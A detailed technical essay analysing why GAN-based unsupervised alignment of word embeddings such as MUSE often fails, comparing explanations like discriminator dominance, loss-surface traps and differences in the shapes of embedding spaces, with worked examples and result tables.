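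Arjovsky and Bottou argue that near a perfect discriminator this direction is mostly noise. D and its slope are both close to zero there, and the gradient of the flipped loss is the slope divided by D (∇ log D = ∇D / D), so small errors in each determine the result. If the errors are independent Gaussian noise, each coordinate of the update follows a Cauchy distribution centred on zero, which has infinite variance. They concede that independence is too strong an assumption, but in their image GAN the gradient under the flipped loss did grow larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, and the updates made the images worse. Similarly, in an experiment in *Lipschitz Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019), the gradient of a least-squares GAN was close to random when the discriminator was unrestricted.

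Arjovsky and Bottou had a further complaint about the flipped loss. Against an optimal discriminator, its gradient is that of KL(q ‖ p) − 2 JSD(p ‖ q), and the minus sign seems to push the two distributions apart. This turns out to be harmless. Writing m = (p + q)/2 and expanding both terms gives

```
KL(q ‖ p) − 2 JSD(p ‖ q) = 2 KL(m ‖ p)
```

which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (2020) likewise concludes that flipped-label training approximately minimises a single divergence. So the flipped loss has the right target, and any trouble lies in the signal that a real discriminator provides along the way.

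If a map can only rotate, the signal can be useless even without noise. Suppose the discriminator separates the clouds by vector length alone. Its score then depends only on ‖v‖, so g at each mapped word points straight towards or away from the origin. Summed over a batch, the gradient on W equals W times a symmetric matrix. A small rotation changes W by W times an antisymmetric matrix (one whose transpose is its negative), and these two kinds of matrices are always perpendicular. The gradient therefore has no component along any rotation, so W does not turn, however strong the gradient is. The gradient only stretches or shrinks the space, which MUSE's orthogonality step works to undo.

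Image GANs can run into this shortcut too. In *EmbeddGAN* (2026), the network acting as the discriminator outputs an embedding, and without constraints it can separate real images from generated ones by the length of their embedding vectors. Scaling the vectors to length one prevents this, but the network can then exploit high-contrast regions of the images, so the design also penalises the network's gradient on real samples. Similarly, the 2018 pairs may have still failed after normalisation because the discriminator found another difference between the clouds.

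### What the identity start does

W starts as the identity, so if two algorithms put their clouds in different places, the discriminator could win before W has moved far, and later updates would be useless. Hartmann and colleagues tested this idea in 2018 by comparing the centres of the clouds. The cosine similarity between the centres was −0.006 for the two Hyperwords embeddings and 0.019 for SVD and GloVe, and they describe the centres as very far apart.

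These cosines are weak evidence of separation. Two unrelated directions in 300 dimensions usually have a cosine near zero, and the three centres lie so close to the origin that their directions hardly matter. The average inner product with the mean vector is roughly the squared length of that mean, so the SVD centre is about 0.06 from the origin and the SGNS centre about 0.01. If the vectors have length one and spread evenly in all directions, their standard deviation along any axis is also about 0.06. A discriminator that relied solely on the difference between the centres would then be right only about 69% of the time.

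By the same estimate, CBOW's centre is about 2.1 from the origin. If two CBOW embeddings start with unrelated axes, their centres are about 2.9 apart, which is further than CBOW's centre is from GloVe's. MUSE aligned CBOW with CBOW almost perfectly but failed completely to align CBOW with GloVe, so a large initial separation does not necessarily prevent alignment.

The difference may be whether W can remove the separation. When the discriminator relies on the direction a from the mapped source centre to the target centre, g equals a for every word. While the discriminator is winning, 1 − D is also close to 1 for every word, so the average update is proportional to aμᵀ, where μ is the source mean. This moves the mapped mean towards the target centre, and the discriminator's advantage shrinks as the centres get closer. However, rotations preserve distance from the origin, so no rotation can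 move CBOW's centre onto GloVe's. If GloVe is the source, μ is almost zero, so the update is too.

Centring removes this obstacle, but the 2018 pairs still scored zero after it. The strongest version of the explanation therefore has to assume another difference that the discriminator learns quickly and that no rotation removes, such as a difference in spread. The explanation then depends on the shapes of the two spaces as well as the speed of the discriminator.

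### Whether the early win is a cause or a symptom

In their 2019 follow-up, Hartmann and colleagues accept that a discriminator's loss drops quickly to zero when the two distributions do not overlap. They argue that this is usually not the case when MUSE starts training, because the raw embedding spaces "are likely to overlap" and so offer the discriminator no trivial solution. They do not measure the overlap, however, and they used fastText vectors for different languages, whose distributions may resemble each other more than those of vectors from two different algorithms.

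Their counts of failed runs are better evidence. They ran MUSE ten times from each of six languages into English and counted a run as a failure if its P@1 was below 2%. Finnish failed once, Turkish twice and Farsi three times, while Estonian, Latvian and Vietnamese each failed nine times. All ten runs for a language started from the same two clouds and the same W, so they had the same initial overlap. They differed only in random factors such as the discriminator's initial weights and the sampling of words. The initial overlap therefore cannot have decided the outcome alone for these pairs, though it may have affected the chance of failure.

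The discriminator's early success could also be a result of a bad map. At a wrong rotation the clouds differ in many places, and the discriminator takes five training steps for every step of W. If W stops improving for any reason, the discriminator learns to separate the clouds and its loss falls, just as it would if the discriminator had become too strong first.

To test whether the early win comes from the clouds or from the wrong map, one could fix W at the Procrustes map and train a fresh discriminator against it. If the discriminator won just as quickly, the clouds would be the cause. Arjovsky and Bottou ran a similar test on images with frozen generators, and the discriminator won against good generators too. So, at least for images, a discriminator's ability to win is weak evidence about how good the generator is.

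An older result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the discriminator always wins when the clouds come from different algorithms. In an appendix to the original MUSE paper, Conneau and colleagues aligned English vectors with English vectors, using skip-gram (the word2vec algorithm that SGNS implements), CBOW and fastText. They report that embeddings from different models aligned essentially perfectly when trained on the same text, and that changing the text from Wikipedia to the Gigaword news corpus hurt alignment more. They do not state in the appendix whether they learned these maps with the adversarial stage or from known word pairs. If they used the adversarial stage, MUSE succeeded on the kind of pair for which Hartmann and colleagues found only zeros.

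### Noise and the Wasserstein distance as tests

If training fails because the clouds do not overlap, a method that gives useful gradients even when they do not overlap should fix it. Arjovsky and Bottou proposed two such methods. One adds continuous random noise to the discriminator's inputs from both clouds, which blurs the distributions until they overlap everywhere, and reduces the noise as training goes on.

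MUSE already uses a crude form of this remedy, dropout of 0.1 on the discriminator's input. This sets about 30 of the 300 numbers to zero, which moves a typical vector by about a third of its length. The change is substantial, although it is not the smooth, gradually shrinking noise in the theory. All the failed MUSE runs used this dropout.

The other remedy replaces the JSD with the Wasserstein distance. If two distributions each consist of a single point and the points are a distance d apart, their JSD is log 2 for every d above zero, so it provides no gradient for training. Their Wasserstein distance is d itself, which falls steadily as the points approach each other. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks*, turned this into a training method, the WGAN. It replaces the discriminator with a network called the critic, which outputs an unbounded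 score with limited steepness. The difference between the critic's average scores on the two distributions estimates the Wasserstein distance. They reported more stable training and no mode collapse (a generator that produces only a few kinds of output).

In 2019, Hartmann and colleagues modified the MUSE code to try Wasserstein GANs (WGANs). A plain WGAN was unsuccessful. They then added a gradient penalty, which keeps the critic's slope close to 1, and tuned its strength and the learning rate with an unsupervised criterion based on the cosine similarity of nearest neighbours. This gave "almost competitive results", but training was no more stable than with the ordinary GAN. Finally, they tried CT-GAN, which adds a consistency term to the penalised WGAN, but it lowered performance and made training less stable. They left all three out of their main comparison.

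So the prediction failed, but only in preliminary trials for which Hartmann and colleagues give no scores, and earlier researchers had extracted usable dictionaries from a plain WGAN followed by Procrustes. The trials also used fastText vectors for different languages. There is no comparable report for pairs of English embeddings trained with different algorithms, where MUSE scored zero and the case for discriminator dominance is strongest.

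The result is stronger evidence against the vanishing-gradient explanation, which the flipped loss had already made doubtful, than against the explanation that the gradient's direction is uninformative. A gradient can be large and steady without leading to the right rotation. A good critic gives each mapped word a gradient towards nearby target vectors, but at a wrong rotation those vectors belong to the wrong words. All the words also share one W, so their gradients can cancel.

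### Stabilised losses since 2018

GAN losses have improved since the 2019 trials. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) analyses a toy GAN whose generator controls the position of a single point. Near the solution, even training with flipped labels mostly circles it if there is no penalty, and approaches it only at a logarithmic rate. In *The relativistic discriminator*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018) had the discriminator estimate whether a given real sample is more realistic than a randomly drawn generated one, instead of judging one sample at a time.

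Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, combined a relativistic loss with two penalties on the slope of the score, one over real samples and one over generated samples:

```
R1 = (γ/2) · mean of ‖∇s(v)‖² over real samples
R2 = (γ/2) · mean of ‖∇s(v)‖² over generated samples
```

Huang and colleagues call the resulting model R3GAN. Its penalties pull the critic's slope towards 0, whereas the WGAN gradient penalty pulls it towards 1. A critic with a slope of 1 at the solution keeps pushing a generator that is already correct. They proved that training with the relativistic loss and either penalty converges if it starts close enough to the solution, and that without a penalty it sometimes does not.

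They tested the losses on StackedMNIST, an image dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image.

| Loss | Kinds of image produced (of 1,000) | KL divergence from the true mix |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN with R1 | training diverged | |
| Relativistic GAN with R1 | training diverged | |
| Ordinary GAN with R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.9270 |
| Relativistic GAN with R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.0781 |

The failed runs with R1 alone are relevant to discriminator dominance because the discriminator's gradient on generated samples exploded in each of them. No value of γ from 0.1 to 100 prevented this, but adding R2 did. The theory guarantees convergence near the solution, but the generator is far from it early in training, and a powerful discriminator can behave badly on generated samples when the penalty covers only real ones. Earlier work on the ordinary GAN had shown that the two penalties approximate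 the effect of adding Gaussian noise to both real and generated samples, so R3GAN approximates Arjovsky and Bottou's first remedy without adding noise.

For alignment, the penalties seem most promising because they limit how sharply the discriminator can separate the clouds early on. The relativistic loss mainly prevents the generator from dropping whole categories of output. An orthogonal W cannot drop categories because it never merges two words, though the non-linear networks in vec2vec could. The convergence proof applies near the solution, but most of the difficulty for MUSE is in getting that close, and by then it has already switched to Procrustes.

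There appears to be no published test of R3GAN's loss on embedding alignment, though *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) includes a relativistic GAN with both penalties as a baseline in a reinforcement-learning problem. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec with what they call the standard GAN loss and left more robust training to future work, so their 3 successes in 15 runs across backbones were with the older kind of loss. Dar removed the discriminator and concluded that adversarial training "may be unnecessary" for reliable alignment.

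## Second explanation: the loss surface has traps and flat regions

In 2018, Hartmann and colleagues blamed local optima for failures to align embeddings from different algorithms. A year later, they blamed saddle points for failures to align embeddings from different languages. At a local optimum, the gradient pushes W back whenever it begins to leave, but starting again from another map can help. At a saddle point, the gradient is zero, but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, so a small disturbance may be enough for training to escape. On a plateau, W has no gradient to follow and most other starting points are just as flat, so a better remedy than restarting is a loss that still slopes when the two clouds do not overlap.

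### Whose optimum

A GAN has two networks and two losses, so "stuck in a local optimum" can mean several things. It can refer to the map alone, with each W scored against the best possible discriminator:

```
V(W) = JSD(target vectors ‖ source vectors mapped by W)
```

The lowest average loss per word that any discriminator can reach against W is log 2 − V(W). Ideal training goes downhill on V, but MUSE never computes V. At each step it follows the loss of W against the current discriminator, so the surface changes with every discriminator update. "Loss surface" can also refer to W and the discriminator together, which may stop changing at a point that is not a minimum for either.

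In 2018, Hartmann and colleagues described the discriminator as stuck in a local optimum, although, as noted above, only W could be. The introduction to their 2019 paper attributes the instability to "a mild form of mode collapse", which a nearly orthogonal W cannot suffer in the usual sense. They conclude from their experiments, however, that "discriminator saddle points" cause the instability.

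### Four clusters on a circle

A small example shows the two faults separately. Suppose the source vectors form four tight clusters on a circle, 90 degrees apart, with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the words. The target cloud is a rotated copy, so W has only one angle to learn, and only one angle is correct because the clusters differ in size.

If W is a quarter turn off, the mapped clusters land exactly on the target clusters but in the wrong proportions. At the four positions the target shares are p = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), the mapped shares are q = (0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2), and their average is m = (0.25, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15). In nats, the units of the natural logarithm:

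```
KL(p ‖ m) = 0.4 ln(0.4/0.25) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.35) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.25) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.15) ≈ 0.057
KL(q ‖ m) = 0.1 ln(0.1/0.25) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.35) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.25) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.15) ≈ 0.074
JSD = (0.057 + 0.074)/2 ≈ 0.065
```

Unless the angle differs from the correct one by a multiple of 90 degrees, the two clouds share no points and the JSD is log 2, about 0.693.

| Error in the angle | JSD | Best discriminator's accuracy | Best discriminator's average loss |
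|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 90° or 270° | 0.065 | 65% | 0.628 |
| 180° | 0.086 | 70% | 0.607 |
| anything else | 0.693 | 100% | 0 |

The surface has one true well, three false ones and a plateau everywhere else. In each false well, every word is mapped to the wrong cluster, although the loss is close to its value for the right map. On the plateau, a map can have the maximum JSD and still be good enough to refine. With an error of 30 degrees, each mapped cluster is still nearer to its true partner than to any other, so nearest-neighbour lookup would find the right cluster for every word and Procrustes could correct the remaining error.

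The last column of the table helps interpret the 2018 loss curves. The discriminator's loss is only slightly below the 0.693 of a perfect alignment when W is caught in a false well, but near zero when W is on the plateau. In the failed runs the loss dropped quickly and did not recover, which looks more like a plateau than a false well. This evidence is only suggestive, because embeddings from different algorithms do not have exactly the same shape. If no rotation makes the clouds hard to tell apart, the loss could be low in a false well too.

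Real clusters have some width. If each cluster is spread along the circle as a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the JSD rises smoothly on either side of each well and comes within about 1% of its maximum once the clusters are about six standard deviations out of line. In the table, a starting angle is counted as having a usable slope if it lies within that range of a well.

| Spread of each cluster (s) | Starting angles with a usable slope | Starting angles that lead to the right map |
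|---|---|---|
| 0° | none | only the right angle itself |
| 1° | about 13% | about 3% |
| 5° | about 67% | about 17% |
| 7.5° | nearly all | about 25% |
| 45° | nearly all | nearly all |

At a spread of 7.5 degrees the wells meet and the plateau is gone, but three quarters of the starting angles now lead into a false well. By 45 degrees the false wells are gone, but the surface is very shallow. The JSD never exceeds about 0.045, and the best discriminator is right at most 63% of the time.

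This also explains why Arjovsky and Bottou wanted to reduce their added noise during training. In this example, training could start with heavy noise, when the right map is the only minimum, and W would stay in that minimum as the noise shrank and the others reappeared. This works here because the cloud's coarse shape, mainly its off-centre mean, already indicates the right angle. If the coarse shape favoured a wrong rotation, the same schedule would lead W into a trap.

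### Mirror images and symmetric clouds

An orthogonal matrix either is a rotation, with determinant 1, or includes a reflection, with determinant −1. The determinant changes continuously with the entries, so no continuous path of orthogonal matrices connects the two kinds. MUSE starts W at the identity, which is a rotation. Its W is only approximately orthogonal, so it could still cross to the other kind if one singular value shrank to zero along the way. The orthogonality step works against this by enlarging small singular values by about 1% after each update.

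The barrier matters in two dimensions because no rotation brings the JSD to zero if the target in the example is a mirror image of the source. The four rotations that line up the clusters have JSDs of 0.024, 0.034, 0.052 and 0.106. They put 0%, 40%, 60% and 0% of the words in the right cluster, so the rotation with the lowest loss puts every word in the wrong cluster.

Restricting the map to rotations should matter very little in 300 dimensions. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) gives the formula for the best rotation when the unrestricted Procrustes solution is a reflection, which is to flip the sign of the last singular direction, the one that contributes least to the match. If the words spread equally in all directions with standard deviation σ, flipping this one direction moves a typical word by about 2σ, while the closest words in the idealised cloud described earlier are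 about 18σ apart. Nearly every word therefore keeps its nearest neighbour, and the refinement step, which allows reflections, can then correct the sign. MUSE's results are consistent with this, since it aligned all five same-algorithm pairs. If the right map for a new pair of embeddings is equally likely to be a rotation or a reflection, the chance that all five needed a rotation is only 1 in 32.

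Symmetry is a more serious obstacle because it can make the right map impossible to identify. If the four clusters are the same size, all four quarter turns and all four mirror images have a JSD of zero. *On the Wasserstein alignment problem* (Pal, Sen and Wong, 2025) gives a continuous example. The source cloud is an even mixture of two round normal distributions in the plane, centred at a and −a, and the map projects it onto a line to match a one-dimensional normal distribution. Both unit vectors perpendicular to a give a perfect match, and the data give no basis for choosing between them.

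The sign flips in Hartmann and colleagues' cube example are all global optima, although the paper counts them as local optima. Training that reaches one has fully minimised its objective, so neither a longer run nor a better optimiser would help. The paper also mentions an infinite version in a footnote, in which the words lie on an evenly spaced grid forming a sphere.

An exact symmetry is unlikely in a real vocabulary, but near-symmetries have similar effects. Suppose the clusters hold 26%, 25%, 25% and 24% of the words. Only the correct rotation then matches the two distributions exactly, but a quarter turn away from it the JSD is only about 0.0003. A discriminator would need a sample of about 1,900 words before the sampling error in a cluster's share fell to one percentage point. High-dimensional clouds can have many near-symmetries. If a cloud is an ellipsoid with a different spread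 along each of 300 axes but no lopsidedness, flipping the sign of any set of axes leaves it unchanged, which gives 2³⁰⁰ equally good maps. Only the lopsidedness of the real cloud can determine the signs.

### The 2019 interpolation experiment

To find out what kind of surface MUSE gets stuck on, Hartmann and colleagues examined the line between a map that MUSE had found and the map that supervised Procrustes gives for the same languages:

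```
W(α) = (1 − α) · W_MUSE + α · W_Procrustes,   α from 0 to 1
```

They did this for the six languages whose failed runs they had counted, each paired with English. At points along the line they measured P@1, the mean cosine similarity of nearest neighbours, and the discriminator's loss over the training data. P@1 and the cosine similarity rose as soon as W moved towards the supervised map, but the discriminator's loss stayed flat until W was very close to it. They inferred that training had no signal towards the right answer. They saw the same pattern in maps displaced from the line at random in perpendicular directions, and concluded that saddle points were the cause.

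The flat start of the curve is good evidence that V is flat there in that one direction. If the discriminator has converged against the failed map, the slope of its loss at α = 0 equals the slope of the best discriminator's loss. The rest of the curve is harder to interpret because Hartmann and colleagues kept the discriminator fixed along the line, whereas in training it would adapt as W moved. A retrained discriminator can only do as well or better, so the fixed discriminator's loss is an upper limit on the best possible loss. If the flat stretch lies near zero, V is at its maximum all along it and the plateau is real. If it lies higher, V could slope even where the curve is flat. Hartmann and colleagues discuss the curve's flatness but not the loss value on the flat stretch.

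The straight line causes a second problem, because the average of two rotations is usually not a rotation. If the two are unrelated, the matrix halfway between them shrinks vectors to about 71% of their length on average. In the four-cluster example, the midpoint between the right map and a half turn is the zero matrix, which sends every word to the origin. MUSE's discriminator evidently uses vector length, so it could detect the shortened vectors in the middle of the line however well they were aligned. MUSE keeps W nearly orthogonal and would never pass through those matrices, so a path of rotations between the two maps would be a fairer test.

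The early rise in P@1 is also weak evidence about the loss surface, because accuracy would rise early along this line on almost any surface. Mixing in some of the right map moves every word towards its true partner, and cosine lookup ignores the vectors getting shorter. In an idealised 300-dimensional cloud with 200,000 candidates, the true partner should overtake the best wrong candidate when α is about 0.23.

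The random directions add little evidence that the surface is flat. A rotation in 300 dimensions has 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 independent directions of change, and the cosine between a random direction and the single most useful one is typically about 0.005. A few random directions would therefore look flat even if a steep descent existed. Hartmann and colleagues concede that the results along the straight line do not rule out other paths of nearly the same length with plenty of signal.

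Even a confirmed saddle point would not explain the failure, because successful GANs can also end at saddle points. In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2020) trained GANs on a mixture of two normal distributions, handwritten digits and small photographs, using both the flipped-label loss and the Wasserstein loss with a gradient penalty. They computed the largest eigenvalues, in magnitude, of the generator's matrix of second derivatives at the best parameters from each run. Some were negative, so the generator was at a saddle point of its own loss even though its output was good. In most cases, the two networks together were at a stable point.

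This is possible because the discriminator changes when the generator starts to slide down the saddle, so the direction that led down now leads up. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball that stays in place on a rotating saddle. A plot with the discriminator held fixed leaves out this reaction, and they warn that the losses along a straight line may be uninformative for GANs. They instead measured the angle between the line and the joint gradient of both networks, and found that training circles its end point on all three datasets. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* gives the corresponding test for a solution. If the matrix that describes how the joint update changes near the solution has an eigenvalue with positive real part, training moves away from the solution even when it starts nearby. This is a third way to fail, but it matches the 2018 runs poorly, because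 their loss fell and stayed low instead of oscillating.

The eigenvalue test would work on MUSE too. At a W where training failed, many negative eigenvalues would point to a saddle, all positive eigenvalues would point to a trap, and eigenvalues near zero would point to a plateau.

### What GAN landscape theory covers

Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020) proved in *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* that the ordinary GAN loss has traps. The original proof that GANs converge relies on the loss being convex in the generated distribution. But training moves a finite number of generated points, and the loss is not convex in their positions.

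The simplest case has two true points and two generated points. The table gives the loss in each arrangement for the ordinary GAN and for a relativistic loss that compares each generated point with a true point paired with it. Both losses are shifted so that they are zero for a perfect match.

| Where the generated points are | Ordinary GAN | Relativistic pairing |
|---|---|---|
| one on each true point | 0 | 0 |
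| both on the same true point | 0.216 | 0.347 |
| one on a true point, one elsewhere | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| neither on a true point | 0.693 | 0.693 |

If both generated points sit on the same true point, one must move away to reach the other true point. Under the ordinary loss, moving away raises the loss from 0.216 to 0.347, so the points are trapped. Under the pairing loss, moving away doesn't change the loss, so the trap becomes a flat stretch. For n distinct true points, Sun and colleagues prove that the ordinary loss has nⁿ − n! suboptimal strict local minima, which is nearly 10 billion for n = 10. With the pairing loss, every arrangement has a continuous path to a perfect one along which the loss never rises. They note that an algorithm may not be able to follow this path, which may include long flat sections.

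The traps affect actual training. In an experiment with 100 points in two clusters, the ordinary GAN stalled at a discriminator loss of about 0.48, the value for the collapsed arrangement (0.693 − 0.216). It eventually escaped, but the pairing version did so roughly three times faster, after about 800 iterations. Sun and colleagues list several reasons why bad minima may do less harm in practice than in the proof, including lucky starting points and long training.

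Neither the theorem about traps nor the guarantee for the pairing loss applies directly to alignment. Every trap in the theorem has at least two generated points in the same place, which an invertible W cannot produce. The guarantee assumes that the generator can move its points along any path. For 50,000 words in 300 dimensions, MUSE would need to control 15 million coordinates to do that, but W has only 90,000 entries. The traps in the four-cluster example arise instead because a rotation has to move all the clusters together. If the clusters could exchange words freely, their proportions would be easy to correct.

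The same restriction makes alignment possible. In Sun and colleagues' setting, all n! ways of placing one generated point on each true point are equally good, but only one pairs every word with its translation. If the generator were completely flexible, the GAN's loss would not favor that one over the others.

### Matching without a discriminator is non-convex too

The surface might be rough because of the discriminator, or because the alignment problem itself is rough. Wasserstein Procrustes helps to separate the two, since it has no discriminator. It looks for an orthogonal matrix Q and a one-to-one matching P that minimise the total squared distance:

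```
min over Q, P:   ‖XQ − PY‖²
```

Each row of X and Y is a word here, so Q multiplies from the right. With Q fixed, finding the best P is a standard assignment problem, and with P fixed, Procrustes gives the best Q. Alternating between these two steps never increases the distance, but the problem is not convex in Q and P together. Grave, Joulin and Berthet (2018) report in *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes* that simple alternation quickly ends in bad local minima, even on small problems.

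The four clusters show why. Suppose they lie on a circle of radius 1, and the loss is the average squared distance under the matching that minimizes it, instead of the JSD. The loss is 0 at the correct angle and rises steadily to 0.748 at an error of about 63 degrees. It then dips to 0.735 at 72 degrees, rises to 0.8 at 90 degrees, and has further minima at 108 degrees (0.735) and 180 degrees (0.8). Errors in the opposite direction give the same values. This loss has no plateau, and starting angles within 63 degrees on either side, about 35% of the circle, lead to the correct map even when the clusters have no width. The other 65% lead to one of five traps. This may be why the Wasserstein GANs in Hartmann and colleagues' trials were no more stable than ordinary ones.

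Pal and colleagues found several local minima in a similarly small simulation. They matched 300 points in a tilted V shape in the plane to 300 points on a line, adjusting a single angle, and plotted the distance against that angle. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the table of correlations between the mapped source coordinates and the matched target coordinates is symmetric at any local minimum. Wrong maps can also produce a symmetric table, so a program cannot use symmetry to tell whether it has found the right map.

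Their main result avoids the traps by allowing a random mixture of maps, chosen independently of the data. They prove that the best mixture has exactly the same loss as the best single map. Optimizing over mixtures is a linear program, so it has no false minima. But the program needs a finite list of candidate maps, which becomes impossibly long in high dimensions. A few hundred maps are enough for a single angle, but the standard bound on the size of a grid covering all orthogonal matrices in d dimensions has an exponent of d², or 90,000 for d = 300.

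In low dimensions, the starting point alone can decide the outcome. In *An in depth look at the Procrustes-Wasserstein distance*, Adamo, Corneli and colleagues (2025) made 50 altered copies of a shape in two or three dimensions by adding points and noise, shuffling the points, and applying a random rotation and reflection. They then ran the same alternating algorithm from four kinds of initial matching. Matchings based on the distances within each cloud usually led to the right answer, and those based on the Fiedler vector, which orders the points by their position in a network of neighbours, were the most reliable. Matchings based on the principal axes often failed, especially in three dimensions. The axes have no natural sign, so Adamo and colleagues had to try every combination of signs. There are four combinations in two dimensions and eight in three, but there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰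 in 300.

These results concern traps that the right map would beat if the search reached it. Whether the right map does have the lowest cost is a separate question, and Even, Ganassali and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Embeddings and Geometric Random Graphs*, answer it for an idealised model. They draw n points from a round normal distribution in d dimensions, rotate and shuffle them, and add noise of size σ to each coordinate. If d is at least 2 log n, the share of points that the lowest-cost solution matches correctly is, with high probability, at least

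```
1 − max(60σ², c₁·d/n, c₂·log n / (d log d))
```

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. For 50,000 words, 2 log n is about 22, so 300 dimensions are more than enough. With little noise and many points the lowest-cost map is nearly right, and any failure in this model is a search failure. The guarantee has limits, since the bound says nothing once σ exceeds about 0.13, and real embeddings are neither round nor independent draws.

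The model's round normal distribution looks the same after any rotation, so in the ideal case V(W) is zero for every orthogonal W and adversarial training provides no information about which W is right. Only the positions of the individual points identify the right map. The matching method uses these positions, but a discriminator could use them only by memorising the points.

Finding the solution with the lowest loss efficiently is much harder. Even and colleagues start from a convex approximation of the problem and then alternate between matching and Procrustes. They could prove success only for a single round with almost no noise. For 100 points and 90% correct matches, their general condition requires a noise level σ below 10⁻²⁶⁰, while their simulations use values such as 0.34. They also note that Grave and colleagues' method has no guarantee.

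Grave and colleagues tested a convex starting point on real word vectors. They trained pairs of English embeddings on 100 million words of news and varied one factor at a time. The table gives accuracy on words ranked 5,000 to 10,000 by frequency.

| What differed between the two embeddings | Random start | Convex start |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed only | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Text | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Context window (2 or 10 words) | 0.39 | 0.987 |
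| Algorithm (skip-gram or CBOW) | 0.59 | 0.985 |

The objective was the same in both columns, so the difference comes from the search. This includes the pair from different algorithms, which is close to the CBOW and fastText pair on which MUSE scored zero. The result shows that the two clouds contain enough information to find the map without a dictionary, and that a bad starting point can be enough to miss it. It does not show that the adversarial loss also favours the right map for such pairs.

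### What success rates say about the basin

Hartmann and colleagues suggested in 2018 that the basin of convergence is very small. MUSE starts W at the identity in every run, so its success rate over random seeds measures how often training from that one starting map reaches the right one, not how large the basin is.

MUSE always starts from the identity, but the axes of separately trained embeddings are unrelated, so for each new pair this start is in effect a random rotation away from the right map. In high dimensions, almost all random rotations are about equally far away. The squared Frobenius distance between two unrelated orthogonal 300 × 300 matrices is about 600 and rarely differs from that by more than 6, so no run starts close to the right map by luck. MUSE still succeeds on most pairs trained with the same algorithm, so for those pairs the basin must extend far from the right map.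 The basin could still be very small for pairs trained with different algorithms.

Grave and colleagues' experiment also suggests that the basin is not a small neighbourhood, since a map can match no words correctly and still be in it. For the pairs that differed in window or algorithm, the convex solution alone had an accuracy of 0.00, but the search that started from it reached 0.987 and 0.985.

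The counts are small. Training succeeded once in ten runs for each of Estonian, Latvian and Vietnamese, which is compatible with true success rates from under 1% to about 45%. For the 3 successes in 15 that Jha and colleagues report across backbones, the range is about 4% to 48%. Rates near the top of these ranges would mean that the right map is fairly easy to reach, while rates near the bottom could mean that training finds it almost by accident.

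Randomly rotating the source vectors before training would directly measure how much the outcome depends on the starting map. The experimenter would try many rotations, with several seeds for each. If some rotations succeeded with nearly every seed and others with none, the starting map would decide the outcome, as it does on a surface divided into wells. If every rotation succeeded equally often, the outcome would depend on chance events during training, such as which differences the discriminator learns first.

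## Third explanation: the two spaces differ in shape

Better starting points and smoother losses help only if the right map scores better than the wrong ones. If the two spaces differ in shape, no rotation makes the clouds identical, and a wrong rotation may leave a smaller difference than the right one, which would be an objective mismatch.

### Shape and accuracy in word translation

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) argued for this view in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*. They turned each embedding space into a graph by linking words to their nearest neighbours. Let A be the matrix of links (1 where two words are linked, 0 elsewhere) and D the diagonal matrix of each word's number of links. The eigenvalues of L = D − A, the graph's Laplacian, depend on the pattern of links but not on which word is where, so comparing two languages this way needs no dictionary.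 The measure is

```
Δ = (λ₁ − μ₁)² + ... + (λₖ − μₖ)²
```

where λ and μ are the eigenvalues of the two Laplacians, largest first, and k is the number of eigenvalues needed to reach 90% of the total, taken from the graph that needs fewer.

Suppose four words form a chain in one language, while in the other one word is linked to the other three. The Laplacian eigenvalues are 3.41, 2, 0.59 and 0 for the chain and 4, 1, 1 and 0 for the hub. The chain reaches 90% of its total with two eigenvalues and the hub needs three, so k is the smaller number, 2, and Δ = (3.41 − 4)² + (2 − 1)² ≈ 1.34. Rotated copies of the same space have a Δ of zero, but a Δ of zero doesn't prove that two spaces are rotated copies, since different graphs can have the same eigenvalues.

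The table gives their results in order of Δ. The last column gives the P@1 of a supervised map fitted to words spelled the same in both languages.

| Language pair | Δ | MUSE, P@1 (%) | Map fitted to identical words, P@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 2.07 | 81.89 | 82.62 |
| English–Polish | 2.56 | 46.83 | 52.63 |
| English–Turkish | 3.14 | 32.71 | 39.22 |
| English–Hungarian | 3.27 | 45.06 | 46.56 |
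| Estonian–Finnish | 3.98 | 29.62 | 24.35 |
| English–Greek | 5.01 | 0.07 | 42.96 |
| English–Estonian | 6.61 | 0.00 | 31.45 |
| English–Finnish | 7.33 | 0.09 | 28.01 |

The correlation between Δ and MUSE's accuracy is about −0.89, though over only eight pairs. In the last two columns, the map fitted to identical words does almost as well for Greek as for Hungarian, while MUSE's accuracy falls from 45% for Hungarian to about 0% for Greek. A difference in shape therefore seems to lower the achievable accuracy gradually but make adversarial training fail abruptly. The abrupt failure could mean that a wrong map now scores better on the objective than the correct one, but it could equally mean that the correct map's basin of convergence has become too small for training to find.

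The Finnish results are a reason not to treat Δ as a limit on what MUSE can do. Finnish has the largest Δ in the table, yet when Hartmann and colleagues ran MUSE from Finnish into English in 2019, only one run in ten failed. The direction was different, and the vectors may have been too, but a shape difference that ruled out alignment should not disappear so easily.

Søgaard and colleagues also found that MUSE did much worse when the two languages' vectors were trained on different kinds of text (parliamentary proceedings, Wikipedia and medical documents), even for English and Spanish. It failed when one language's vectors were trained with skip-gram and the other's with CBOW. Hartmann and colleagues then found the same failure when both sets of vectors were English.

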